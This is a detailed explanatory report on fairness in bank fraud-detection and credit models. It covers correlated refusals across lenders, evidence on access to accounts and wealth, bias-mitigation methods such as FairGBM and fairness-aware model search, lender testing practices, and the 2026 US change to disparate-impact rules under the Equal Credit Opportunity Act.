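In experiments on three datasets often used in fairness research, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than expected by chance. Building models for different tasks from one large pre-trained model had mixed effects. No comparable measurements seem to exist for banks.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from job applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses candidates with online games. Its models recommended against 41.8% of applications to the average position. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all of them, compared with about 3% if every position had rejected that share independently. Among people who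 applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all of them, compared with an expected 0.02% or so.

The candidates' results came from largely the same games, and pymetrics reused each person's results for up to 330 days. Banks similarly judge an applicant on the same credit file wherever that person applies. The researchers also had 495 of the models score about 900 applicants for jobs they hadn't applied for. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, but people would have had to apply to about 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

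Some of this correlation may reflect real differences between candidates, since a weak candidate would do badly at many firms even if each had its own test. The researchers argue against this explanation by citing an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections looked independent. But the invented candidates were designed to be equally attractive, so there were few real differences to produce a correlation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from sharing a vendor.

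#### Whether sharing shuts more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture usually changes who misses out without changing how many people do. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 candidates will have no job whether or not the firms share a ranking. They think lending works much the same way, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

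They concede that the argument fails when every decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed score. Fraud checks fit this exception well, because a bank doesn't have a fixed number of current accounts to give out, and refusing one person doesn't free up a place for another. Shared errors therefore probably do shut more people out of basic accounts. The effect in lending is less clear, since a lender can often raise more money if it finds more good borrowers.

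Monoculture can help some applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a market with many applicants and decision-makers. In the model, more applicants were matched to their first choice when decision-makers shared an algorithm. Outcomes also depended less on how many applications each person submitted. If banks' errors are independent, people with the time and confidence to try five banks have an advantage over those who give up after one.

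*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) argues that inequality can grow when decision-makers agree more about one group than about another. For example, banks might agree more about recent immigrants if every bank has only the same sparse credit file on them, while long-standing customers also have a history with their own bank.

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture is that it can stop everyone from learning. They modelled people who repeatedly choose the option that has done best so far. If a good option does badly at first by chance, these people abandon it and never discover their mistake. The researchers proved that, over a long enough time, several separate groups of such people identify the best option more often than one group that shares all its information. In lending, the abandoned option might be an unfamiliar kind of borrower. A lender with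 a different model might lend to these borrowers and find that they repay, but if all lenders share a model, none of them will lend to these borrowers and find out. The researchers add that a shared system can avoid much of this problem by experimenting deliberately or by pooling information from several models.

### Gaps in wealth and access to accounts

Linking refusals to household wealth requires different evidence. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances measured median household wealth in 2022, and a 2023 survey by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) measured the share of households without a bank account.

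| Households | Median wealth, 2022 | Without a bank account, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | $285,000 | 1.9% |
| Hispanic | about $62,000 | 9.5% |
| Black | about $45,000 | 10.6% |
| All | about $193,000 | 4.2% |

Income affects account ownership even more. About a fifth of households with incomes below $15,000 have no account, while almost all households with incomes above $75,000 have one.

These figures don't show that refusals cause the wealth gap. Nearly nine in ten black households have a bank account, so a lack of accounts can explain little of the $240,000 difference between the typical white household and the typical black one. The most common reason households give for not having an account is that they don't have enough money to meet minimum balance requirements, so in many cases low wealth is the cause of having no account rather than the result. Refusals could still matter a good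 deal to the poorest households, and being refused a mortgage could matter to wealthier families.

### Causal studies of access

Economists test whether access to an account or credit itself makes people wealthier by studying events that gave some people access for reasons unrelated to their finances.

Claire Célerier and Adrien Matray (2019), in *Bank-Branch Supply, Financial Inclusion, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied what happened as US states lifted limits on branches of out-of-state banks at different times between 1994 and 2005. After a state lifted its limits, the number of branches grew and more low-income households opened accounts. Those households then built up more savings in interest-bearing accounts, were more likely to own assets such as cars, could borrow more easily and were less likely to suffer financial strain. A new branch may also bring cheaper loans or help local businesses,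 so having an account may not explain all of these gains.

Luke Stein and Constantine Yannelis (2020) studied a much earlier case in *Financial Inclusion, Human Capital, and Wealth Accumulation*. The Freedman's Savings Bank opened after the American Civil War to serve formerly enslaved people and other black Americans, and its branches reached different places at different times. Families with accounts were more likely to send their children to school, be able to read, own a business and have property wealth. They found no such effects in places where the bank planned a branch but never built it, which makes it less likely that the results came from the bank choosing promising towns. This is the most direct evidence that access to accounts can raise a disadvantaged racial group's wealth. But most of these families previously had no access to any bank, while someone refused by one today can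 usually try several others. The bank also collapsed in 1874, and many depositors lost savings.

Some evidence on credit comes from bankruptcy records. In the United States, one type of personal bankruptcy disappears from credit reports after seven years and another after ten. Will Dobbie, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared the two groups of filers around the time the first group's bankruptcies were removed. That group's credit scores rose sharply and they borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages, but their employment and earnings didn't change. A bad record therefore restricts borrowing, but the study doesn't show that removing it makes people richer, since new debt adds to what they owe as well as what they can buy.

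By contrast, *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman, 2018) found that people in Sweden whose past defaults stayed on record for longer were less likely to be employed. The effect of a bad record may depend on how much employers in a country rely on credit reports.

*Expanding Credit Access* (2010), by Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, is the closest study to a test of reversing refusals. They persuaded a South African lender to reconsider applicants it had narrowly refused and to approve some of them at random. The loans were small and had annual interest rates of about 200%. Even so, over the following 6 to 12 months, the approved applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and went hungry less often than those who were still refused. The experiment shows that a refusal can make someone poorer, but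 it covered one lender and a short period, and it wasn't designed to measure gaps between groups.

### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

Approval can also harm applicants. In *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman (2019) studied a payday lender in Texas that approved applicants above a fixed score. First-time applicants just above the cutoff were more likely to go bankrupt within two years than those just below it. The two groups were almost identical except for the lender's decision, so the loans probably caused the difference.

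Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined what this means for rules that require lenders to treat groups equally. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower with probability p of repaying, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p)

If repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, a loan raises the expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If 100 people with a 60% chance of repaying each get a loan, 60 repay and 40 default, so their average score falls by 15 points.

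The lender's break-even point is different from the borrower's. If a default costs the lender four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money on average only from people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A lender that maximizes profit therefore refuses people with a chance between 67% and 80%, even though a loan would help them on average. Lending somewhat more to a disadvantaged group can raise the group's average score, but lending much more can lower it.

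The researchers applied the model to about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003 and compared three policies. One maximized profit, one required equal approval rates for black and white applicants, and one required equal approval rates for black and white applicants who would repay. When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, the policy of equal approval rates for all applicants led the lender to approve so many risky black applicants that the group's average score fell. The other two policies didn't have this effect. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the lender was so cautious that none of the policies lowered the group's average score.

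Liu and colleagues also found that equal approval rules are less likely to do harm if the lender underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people who are safer than they look. This may not apply to black borrowers in the United States today, because Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores made them look safer on average than they turned out to be.

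The model shows a risk in one way of raising approval rates, but it doesn't show that wrongful refusals are harmless. It tracks credit scores instead of wealth, covers only one round of lending, and assumes that a refusal doesn't change the applicant's score. Even under that assumption, the gap between the groups tends to grow if a lender refuses more good borrowers in one group, because the other group's good borrowers get loans and improve their scores. The risk has little bearing on an honest person who wants a current account without an overdraft, because there is no loan to default on.

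Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, extended this approach to ask when a fairer policy would eventually benefit the lender too. They compared policies that looked like reasonable compromises between profit and fairness before the lender adopted them, then measured them again after their decisions had changed people's scores. One version of fairness in their model helps the worse-off group without lowering approvals in either group. Under that version, a lender that gives fairness little weight can do better by giving it more, provided that lending to disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point makes them cheaper to serve later than refusing them would.

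This happened in their simulations with US credit scores when the lender counted only the results of loans it had made. A version of fairness that only equalizes groups can lower approvals in the better-off group, so the lender's gains from one group must also outweigh its losses from the other. Valdrighi and colleagues add that a lender that judges itself by the accuracy of its predictions may see an improvement when its applicants are worse off, because more of its refusals are correct if more of the people it refuses would default.

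### Which links have been measured

Jesus and colleagues warn that denying a group credit "may perpetuate or even widen existing wealth inequality gaps." This claim depends on several steps, some much better supported than others.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models wrongly refuse some groups more often | An age gap on synthetic bank applications, and noisier credit scores for minority mortgage applicants | Partly measured |
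| Wrongful flags make later fraud models worse | Simulated retraining on one bank's applications | Simulated |
| Other banks refuse the same people | Correlated rejections in hiring | Inferred for banks |
| People without accounts or credit build less wealth | Studies of new bank branches, and a lending experiment that measured income | Measured in other settings |
| Refusals widen the wealth gap between groups | None | Inferred |

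The third step is the weakest one before the conclusion, because nobody seems to have published data on what happens to honest people after a fraud model refuses them. If most of them soon open an account elsewhere, even a large gap in false positive rates will barely affect wealth.

No study appears to measure the whole chain. Researchers could do so by following people whose fraud scores fell just above or just below a bank's threshold, much as Skiba and Tobacman compared payday loan applicants. They would have to find out which refused applicants were honest, then track their accounts, debts and savings for several years and compare the results by age, race and income. Banks hold the scores, but the rest of the information is in credit files, tax records and other banks' systems, and the people who matter most to the study have the fewest records.

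## Building models with smaller group gaps

A bank can narrow a gap in wrongful refusals without knowing how the gap affects anyone's wealth. It can change the data a model learns from, how the model learns, which finished model it uses, or the threshold for refusing an application. Most of the evidence on fraud models comes from researchers at Feedzai, who tested these methods on real account-opening applications. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate among age groups by the highest, so a ratio of 100% means that the model flags honest applicants in every age group equally often.

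If the bank keeps its overall false positive rate at 5%, closing the gap between groups changes whom it wrongly refuses but not how many. Judging by the results of Jesus and colleagues, a model at this limit flags about 3% of honest younger applicants and 11% of honest older ones. Among 100,000 honest applicants, moving both groups to 5% would spare about 1,350 older people and wrongly flag about 1,350 more younger people. That may still be worthwhile if older people have fewer other banks to turn to. Reducing the total requires other measures, such as a second check on the people the model flags.

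| Method | Whose group the bank must know | When it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling, reweighting or relabelling the data | Past applicants | The model simply has weaker evidence about one group |
| Fairness constraint in training | Past applicants | The gap closes on the training data but reopens among new applicants |
| Search over model settings | Past applicants used to compare models | No candidate is both fair and accurate, or a group is too small to compare them |
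| Thresholds by group | Past applicants and every new one | The bank doesn't know applicants' groups, or its fraud records are wrong |

### Changing the training data

The simplest form of resampling discards honest applications from the group with the lower fraud rate until the groups' rates match. Suppose a bank has 80,000 younger applicants with a fraud rate of 0.9% and 20,000 older ones with a rate of 1.8%. Discarding 40,000 of the younger group's honest applications doubles its rate to 1.8%, so age alone no longer helps the model predict fraud. Reweighting has a similar effect but keeps every record and counts some more heavily than others.

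Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, developed a way to choose which records to keep or count more. They train one model to predict fraud and another to predict the applicant's age group. For each record, they then calculate how uncertain each prediction is:

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty equals 1 when the predicted probability is 50% and only 0.08 when it is 99%. A record's value is a weighted average of the uncertainty about its fraud status and the uncertainty about its age group. The model probably learns something new from records whose fraud status is hard to predict, and it is less likely to learn to use age from records whose age group is hard to predict.

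On the real applications, altering the training data improved the fairness ratio by up to 40 percentage points while reducing the share of fraud caught by less than one point. Reweighting records generally worked better than discarding them. The best results probably overstate the improvement somewhat. The researchers trained 25 models on each of nearly 200 altered versions of the data, but only 25 on the unaltered data. With thousands of models, some will do well on the test months by luck.

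Relabelling is meant to correct wrong records, such as those of honest people whom the bank blocked and recorded as fraudsters. The method in *GFLC* (2025) scores each record on how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much the record's label differs from those of the ten most similar applications, and whether changing the label would bring the groups' recorded fraud rates closer together. It then changes the highest-scoring labels, aiming to bring each group's rate within 5% of the overall rate.

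To test the method, the researchers shuffled the ages in one of the Bank Account Fraud datasets, so that age had no connection with fraud. They then gave 5%, 10% or 20% of one age group the wrong label. A model corrected with the new method had an AUC of 0.874 at the 5% error rate and 0.799 at 20%, compared with 0.813 and 0.752 for an earlier method. The model corrected with the new method also flagged the two groups at almost equal rates whatever the threshold. The comparison is uneven because the earlier method's figures are averages over 50 random sets of settings, while the new method used one chosen set.

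A bigger problem is that shuffling the ages guaranteed that the groups' true fraud rates were equal. In the example above, where thieves really use older people's names twice as often, the method would relabel about 134 frauds as honest and 101 honest applications as fraudulent. A bank should therefore use the method only if it has good reason to think the difference in its records is false.

### Adding a constraint to training

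Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, changed the training process of LightGBM, the method that builds decision trees in sequence. Ordinary LightGBM adds whichever tree most reduces prediction errors. FairGBM instead tries to minimize

prediction error + λ × (gap in false positive rates − allowed gap)

where λ is the weight on fairness. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Add a tree that reduces the whole expression at the current value of λ.
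2. Measure the gap. If it exceeds the allowed gap, raise λ; otherwise lower λ, but never below zero.

A false positive rate changes only when an applicant's score crosses the threshold, so it usually doesn't show which small change to the model would help. In the first step, FairGBM therefore replaces the rate with a smooth penalty of −ln(1 − p) for each honest applicant, where p is the estimated probability of fraud. The penalty is 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.69 when p is 50%. The second step still uses the actual false positive rates.

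Because the formula penalizes only the gap, training lowers scores for honest people in the worse-treated group and raises them for honest people in the other group. A bank that finds the increase unacceptable would have to penalize the worse-treated group's false positive rate instead of the gap.

On the account-opening data, LightGBM without a constraint had a fairness ratio of at most about 33%, meaning it flagged honest people in one age group at least three times as often as in another. A rival method had a ratio of 98.4% but caught only 23.7% of the fraud, too little to be useful to most banks, while FairGBM caught 65.9%. FairGBM also produces a continuous score, so the bank can choose the threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate, while some rival methods output only a yes or no.

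FairGBM's mathematical guarantee holds only if the bank picks one of the partly trained versions of the model at random for each applicant, so two people with identical applications could get different answers. Using only the final version avoids this and often works about as well, but the guarantee no longer applies. A small gap in training also doesn't ensure a small gap later, as the experiment with the age-blind neural network showed.

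### Searching many model settings

The earliest of these results on account-opening fraud required no new training method. In 2021, Cruz and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models of five types and found that models catching similar shares of fraud could differ widely in fairness. A bank that compares models only by how much fraud they catch will probably pick an unfair one without knowing that a fairer one was available.

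Their search was based on Hyperband, a standard method that saves computing time by dropping weak candidates early. In one round, it trains 81 combinations of settings on about 1% of the data, keeps the best third, trains those on three times as much data, and continues until one is left. The fairness-aware version ranks candidates by

α × share of fraud caught + (1 − α) × fairness ratio

and adjusts α during the search. If the candidates so far catch fraud well but are unfair, it gives fairness more weight. The researchers also adapted TPE, which uses earlier results to guess which settings to try next.

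| Search method | Fraud caught | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Hyperband, also rewarding fairness | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| TPE, also rewarding fairness | 59.2% | 80.0% |

Models from the fairness-aware Hyperband search had more than double the fairness ratio of those from the ordinary search and approved 411 more honest older applicants a month, but they caught 6% less fraud. These figures are averages over 15 searches, and the models were evaluated on a separate test set at the end, so luck is a less likely explanation here than in the data-valuation study.

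Searching among candidate models for one with smaller group gaps is probably the easiest method for a bank to adopt, since banks already compare many models before choosing one. The models don't need group data as an input, and the bank can limit access to that data to the people who evaluate the models.

### Setting thresholds by group

A bank can also keep the model unchanged and adjust the threshold for each group. It takes recent applications with known outcomes and sets each group's threshold at the score that 5% of that group's honest applicants exceed.

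If a bank sets a separate threshold for each group, it may accept one applicant and refuse another with the same score because they belong to different groups, which may be unlawful. The bank also has to know every new applicant's group. It has people's ages, but Cruz and colleagues object that it would have to ask all its customers about other characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. Thresholds are also harder to set for small groups. If a bank has records of only 200 honest people in a group, the group's threshold depends on the scores of about ten of them.

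### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same business purpose about as well as the original, with a smaller gap between groups. Lenders disagree about what "about as well" means, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) lists three rules they use. An alternative may qualify if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the original model's, within the original's margin of error, or better than that of the version the lender used before.

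The researchers ran such searches on three public datasets. They trained five types of model with different inputs and settings, applied standard methods for reducing gaps to some of them, and kept the models whose accuracy was within 10% of the best. This left 250 to 464 models per dataset. They measured the gap as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Dataset | What the models predicted | Groups compared | An alternative that the search found |
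|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | Men and women | Nearly no gap, for a 4.5% loss of accuracy |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | White and non-white people | Gap 0.75 percentage points smaller, for a loss of accuracy within 1% |
| HMDA, Boston area | Mortgage approval | White and non-white people | Smaller gap and higher accuracy |

The mortgage result is the weakest evidence, although it sounds the most impressive. The researchers deliberately started from a model that others beat on both accuracy and fairness, to illustrate what a lender might deploy if it had never considered fairness. This is realistic, but it doesn't show how often a lender could get a fairer model without losing accuracy. Some of the most accurate models did come from methods designed to reduce the gap, which suggests that searching for a fairer model can accidentally produce a more accurate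 one.

On the German Credit data, the choice of model depends on the lender's rule for trading accuracy against a smaller gap. The most accurate model had a gap of between 10 and 15 percentage points, and an alternative almost removed it. A lender that accepts an accuracy loss of at most 2% would reject the alternative, but a lender willing to give up one point of accuracy for each point off the gap would accept it. On the Adult data, the second lender would reject an alternative that the first would accept.

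These gaps are calculated from all favourable predictions, correct or not, so they don't measure differences in wrongful refusals. The Adult data comes from the 1994 census and doesn't concern lending. Accuracy would also be a poor measure of a fraud model, because fraud is so rare. A bank searching for a fairer one should compare models by how much fraud they catch at a fixed false positive rate, as the Feedzai researchers did.

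### What US lenders do

Few lenders search this thoroughly. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, about how US financial institutions test models for discrimination. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for this testing. Lenders typically sort models by risk, check the inputs for proxies, and run the most extensive tests on models that approve or price loans.

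When a test finds a gap, most lenders rely on "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and check whether the gap shrinks. This often fails with complex models, which can put more weight on the remaining proxies for group membership. A few lenders instead trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

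Many lenders would accept almost no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that a lender may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet reject a fairer model that performs slightly worse. Business executives usually make the final decision and can overrule the fair lending team.

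Many lenders also withhold group data from the people who build the models, for fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. At one firm, modellers weren't allowed to see the test results, and the fair lending team told them to change the model without saying what was wrong with it. Another firm gave modellers a tool that estimated the gap but limited how often they could use it, because after enough attempts they could have worked out applicants' race. This separation makes it nearly impossible to constrain the gap during training. Lenders can still search many settings if a separate team measures the gap for each finished candidate model, and some lenders' lawyers had approved that approach.

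Some testing is mainly for show. An engineer who had worked as a regulator said many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy regulators. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data because it wasn't sure what it would change. The study may make practice look better than it is, because it included no small institutions and people may describe their own work favourably. The interviews also took place before recent federal cutbacks in fair lending supervision, and most interviewees considered that supervision the main reason for doing the work.

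#### Whether fraud models get the same tests

Black and colleagues report nothing about fraud models, so their interviews don't show whether banks test these models as they do credit models. One interviewee said that the risk of discrimination rises the closer a model is to the consumer. By that standard, banks should fully test any fraud model that can refuse applicants.

Other evidence suggests that fraud models have received less attention. In 2021, Cruz and colleagues wrote that banks developing fraud models optimize a single measure of performance, such as the share of fraud caught. Kamalaruban and colleagues knew of no published bias audit of card-payment models before their own in 2024. Both teams worked mainly for companies that sell fraud software, so they know the market but may gain from pointing out what it lacks.

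Even the tests used on credit models might miss the best-documented gap in fraud detection, the threefold gap between age groups in the account-opening data. An engineer told Black and colleagues that testing mostly covered race and sex.

### Extra verification and human review

A bank can reduce the harm from wrongful flags, without changing the model, by checking flagged people instead of refusing them. Suppose 10% of honest people give up when the bank asks for more proof, as in FICO's survey, and the check wrongly rejects 10.5% of the rest, as the best identity product did in the US government's test. About 19% of the honest people the model flags would still give up or be rejected.

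With false positive rates of 11% for older people and 3% for younger ones, the bank would then lose about 2.1% of honest older applicants and 0.6% of honest younger ones. The ratio between the groups would stay the same, but wrongful refusals would fall by about four-fifths. This assumes that the second check works equally well for everyone. A product like the one that rejected more than 21% of black participants would add a new gap, so the bank should offer another way to prove identity, such as visiting a branch. No published trial seems to have measured how extra verification affects group gaps at a real bank.

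Human review is more expensive. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 5,450 applications flagged in the earlier example would take about 1,360 hours, or a month's work for eight or nine people. The bank could reduce the work by reviewing only applications with scores near the threshold, though an honest applicant with a very high score arguably needs a review most.

Review can also keep false fraud labels out of the next model's training data, as long as the bank records the people it clears as honest. But reviewers can be biased too, as Citi's were, so the bank should measure gaps in its final decisions as well as in the model's flags.

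### Reasons, appeals and ways to reverse a refusal

An applicant who knows why they were refused may be able to correct an error or improve their next application. Appeals help only people who have the time and confidence to make them.

Software can calculate a "counterfactual explanation" for a credit decision, which is the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision, such as owing $2,000 less on credit cards. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) tested whether making a model's decisions fairer also makes these changes equally easy for different groups. They used five public datasets on credit and income, three types of model and three ways of finding the smallest change, and generated 3,357 suggested changes.

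Effort here is the average change across an applicant's details, with each detail on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any correction, disadvantaged groups needed 0.0076 more effort on average. Reweighting the data raised this gap to 0.0121, and resampling to balance group sizes raised it to 0.0125, even though both methods had made predictions fairer on several datasets. For a form with 20 details, an extra 0.012 is equivalent to moving one detail by about a quarter of its range. A fairer approval rate therefore doesn't guarantee that refused applicants in different groups can get approved with equal effort.

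The gap in effort between groups depended more on the method of finding changes for applicants to make than on the type of credit model. A method that copied the details of a similar approved applicant put a greater burden on disadvantaged groups, possibly because the data contained fewer approved people like them. A method that searched freely for small changes produced almost no gap. A lender could therefore reduce the gap by changing how it generates advice, without changing the credit model.

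Cavus and Yardimci recommend another correction, preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes records near the decision boundary. It reduced the gap between groups in how many details people had to change to get a favourable prediction, but it overcorrected. On the Adult data, among people who actually had high incomes, women became 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely as men to get a favourable prediction, far above the paper's limit of 1.25.

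The size of the effects is uncertain. The study counted a gap in a disadvantaged group's favour as zero, so random variation alone would produce a positive average. It also examined at most 50 refused people per group in each test. On one dataset of home-equity loans, the uncorrected models appeared to favour people with short credit histories by a ratio of about 1.7. One would expect the opposite, so the labels may be reversed.

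The study didn't cover fraud, where this kind of advice makes little sense. Getting a different email address wouldn't make an honest applicant any more honest, and the same advice would help a thief. A wrongly flagged person needs a way to prove their identity.

### Whether fairer treatment helps fraudsters

Banks have reason to worry that explaining refusals will teach thieves how to avoid being refused. No study seems to have measured this effect, which probably depends on how much the bank reveals. If a bank says it could not confirm an address, an honest applicant knows which document to bring, but a thief learns little. A list of the model's inputs and their weights would show thieves how to get approved. Even when banks give no reasons, organized fraudsters can learn a good deal by sending in many applications and seeing which succeed.

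There is better evidence on how much more fraud fairer models let through. The bank in the study by Cruz and colleagues received more than 500,000 applications in six months, or roughly 83,000 a month, of which about 830 were fraudulent. Catching 64.0% of these instead of 68.4% would let through about 37 more frauds a month, while approving 411 more honest older people. But if the overall false positive rate stayed at 5%, the bank would have refused about as many additional younger people, so it would have lost money to the extra fraud without gaining customers. If the share of frauds caught fell by less than one percentage point, as in the best results of Pombal and colleagues, at most about eight more frauds a month would get through.

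A looser threshold for everyone would bring in more honest customers and more thieves. Pombal and colleagues note that a bank may lose more by driving away honest customers than it gains by detecting fraud, but they give no figures.

These tests all assume that thieves won't change their behavior. If a bank sets a more lenient threshold for older people, thieves have more reason to use older people's names, and the group the bank meant to help could suffer more identity theft. Results on past applications can't show how large this effect would be.

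Extra verification avoids much of this difficulty because the bank can keep flagging the same applications. If about 81% of the 4,950 honest people flagged in the earlier example passed the second check, and 10% of the 500 fraudsters did, the bank would gain about 4,000 customers and let through 50 more frauds. Refusing everyone flagged would be more profitable only if a fraud cost more than about 80 times what an honest customer brings in, leaving aside the cost of the checks. The 10% is an assumption, and a weak check could let through far more, so a bank would need to test how often a product rejects honest people and passes fraudsters before relying on it.

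## Which laws apply to credit and fraud decisions

A refused applicant's rights depend on what the bank refused and why. US law gives people applying for credit much stronger protection than people who only want a bank account. EU law guarantees most residents a basic account, but it exempts fraud models from its strictest AI rules.

| Decision | United States (federal law) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
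| Loan refused on credit risk | Ban on discrimination, specific reasons, no right to human review | Ban on discrimination, an explanation, human review |
| Loan refused on suspicion of fraud | The same, though the reasons may reveal little | Human review of fully automated decisions, but no high-risk duties under the AI Act |
| Account refused | Little beyond a ban on intentional racial discrimination, plus a notice if the bank used a screening report | Right to a basic account, with written reasons for a refusal |
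| Account frozen | Few specific limits | Notice and reasons when a bank blocks a card, with exceptions |

### A loan refused on credit risk

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. They also can't penalize people for receiving public assistance or for using certain consumer rights. The Fair Housing Act also protects mortgage applicants from discrimination based on disability, among other things, but it doesn't cover age.

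Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan generally has 30 days to tell the applicant. It must give its main reasons or explain how to get them, and "you did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau, disclose any score it used, and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Neither law entitles the applicant to have a person review the decision.

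#### The three-step test

Until July 2026, Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements ECOA, recognized disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need about as well.

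Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than a year, and as a result approves 45% of black applicants and 60% of white applicants. That gap would probably satisfy the first step. The lender might answer that recent movers default more often. The applicants could then try to show that using rent records instead would predict default just as well and raise the approval rate for black applicants to 55%.

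Nobody has to prove a motive, which matters because models can produce gaps between groups that no employee intended or noticed. Applicants also don't have to prove that anyone was wrongly refused, since the first step counts all refusals. Evidence of wrongful refusals helps mainly in the later steps, because a rule that turns away many good borrowers is harder to defend as a business need.

#### The federal rule of April 2026

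The CFPB published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that creditors must still give reasons for a refusal.

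Under the new wording, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people with a protected characteristic. A lender that chose certain postcodes to avoid black borrowers would still break the law, but probably not one whose model learned to penalize those postcodes without anyone intending it. The law is less clear for a lender that discovers the model's effect on black borrowers and keeps using it. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has distinguished between intending a harmful effect and merely knowing about it, so this lender might also escape liability, though its test results could become evidence against it.

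The Bureau's main argument is that ECOA lacks the kind of wording that helped persuade the Supreme Court to rule, in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. That Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase about results rather than motives. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The Bureau adds that earlier regulators justified ECOA's disparate-impact test entirely by congressional reports instead of the words of the law.

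The Bureau also has practical and constitutional objections to disparate-impact claims. It fears that lenders will balance their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, or drop policies that would have widened access to credit. Many commenters argued that AI makes these claims more necessary, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The Bureau replied that the claims could burden developers and users of AI models that expand credit, and that in any case Congress had chosen not to allow them.

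NCLC reads "on the basis of" differently. The Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and a 1976 Senate report cites *Griggs* as a guide for applying ECOA. Other opponents point out that punitive damages under ECOA depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau answers that this factor could refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

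The strongest point against the Bureau's position is that *Inclusive Communities* also applied disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act's home-loan provision, which has no phrase about results and closely resembles ECOA. The Bureau responds that this provision sits close to language that does imply disparate impact, including an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the Act did not cover disparate impact, and that ECOA has no similar language. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court said so little about the lending provision that both sides can find some support in its decision.

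Lower courts haven't settled the question either. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding the issue. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts don't have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, so applicants can still bring these claims and ask a judge to reject the Bureau's view.

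Applicants who sue may have trouble collecting damages even if they win. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could therefore argue that it owes nothing for disparate impact that occurred while the 2026 rule was in force.

#### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the non-profit Rise Economy, and two firms that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the Bureau in Washington on 27 May 2026. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it applies for now. The two sides are due to finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the loser will probably appeal and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

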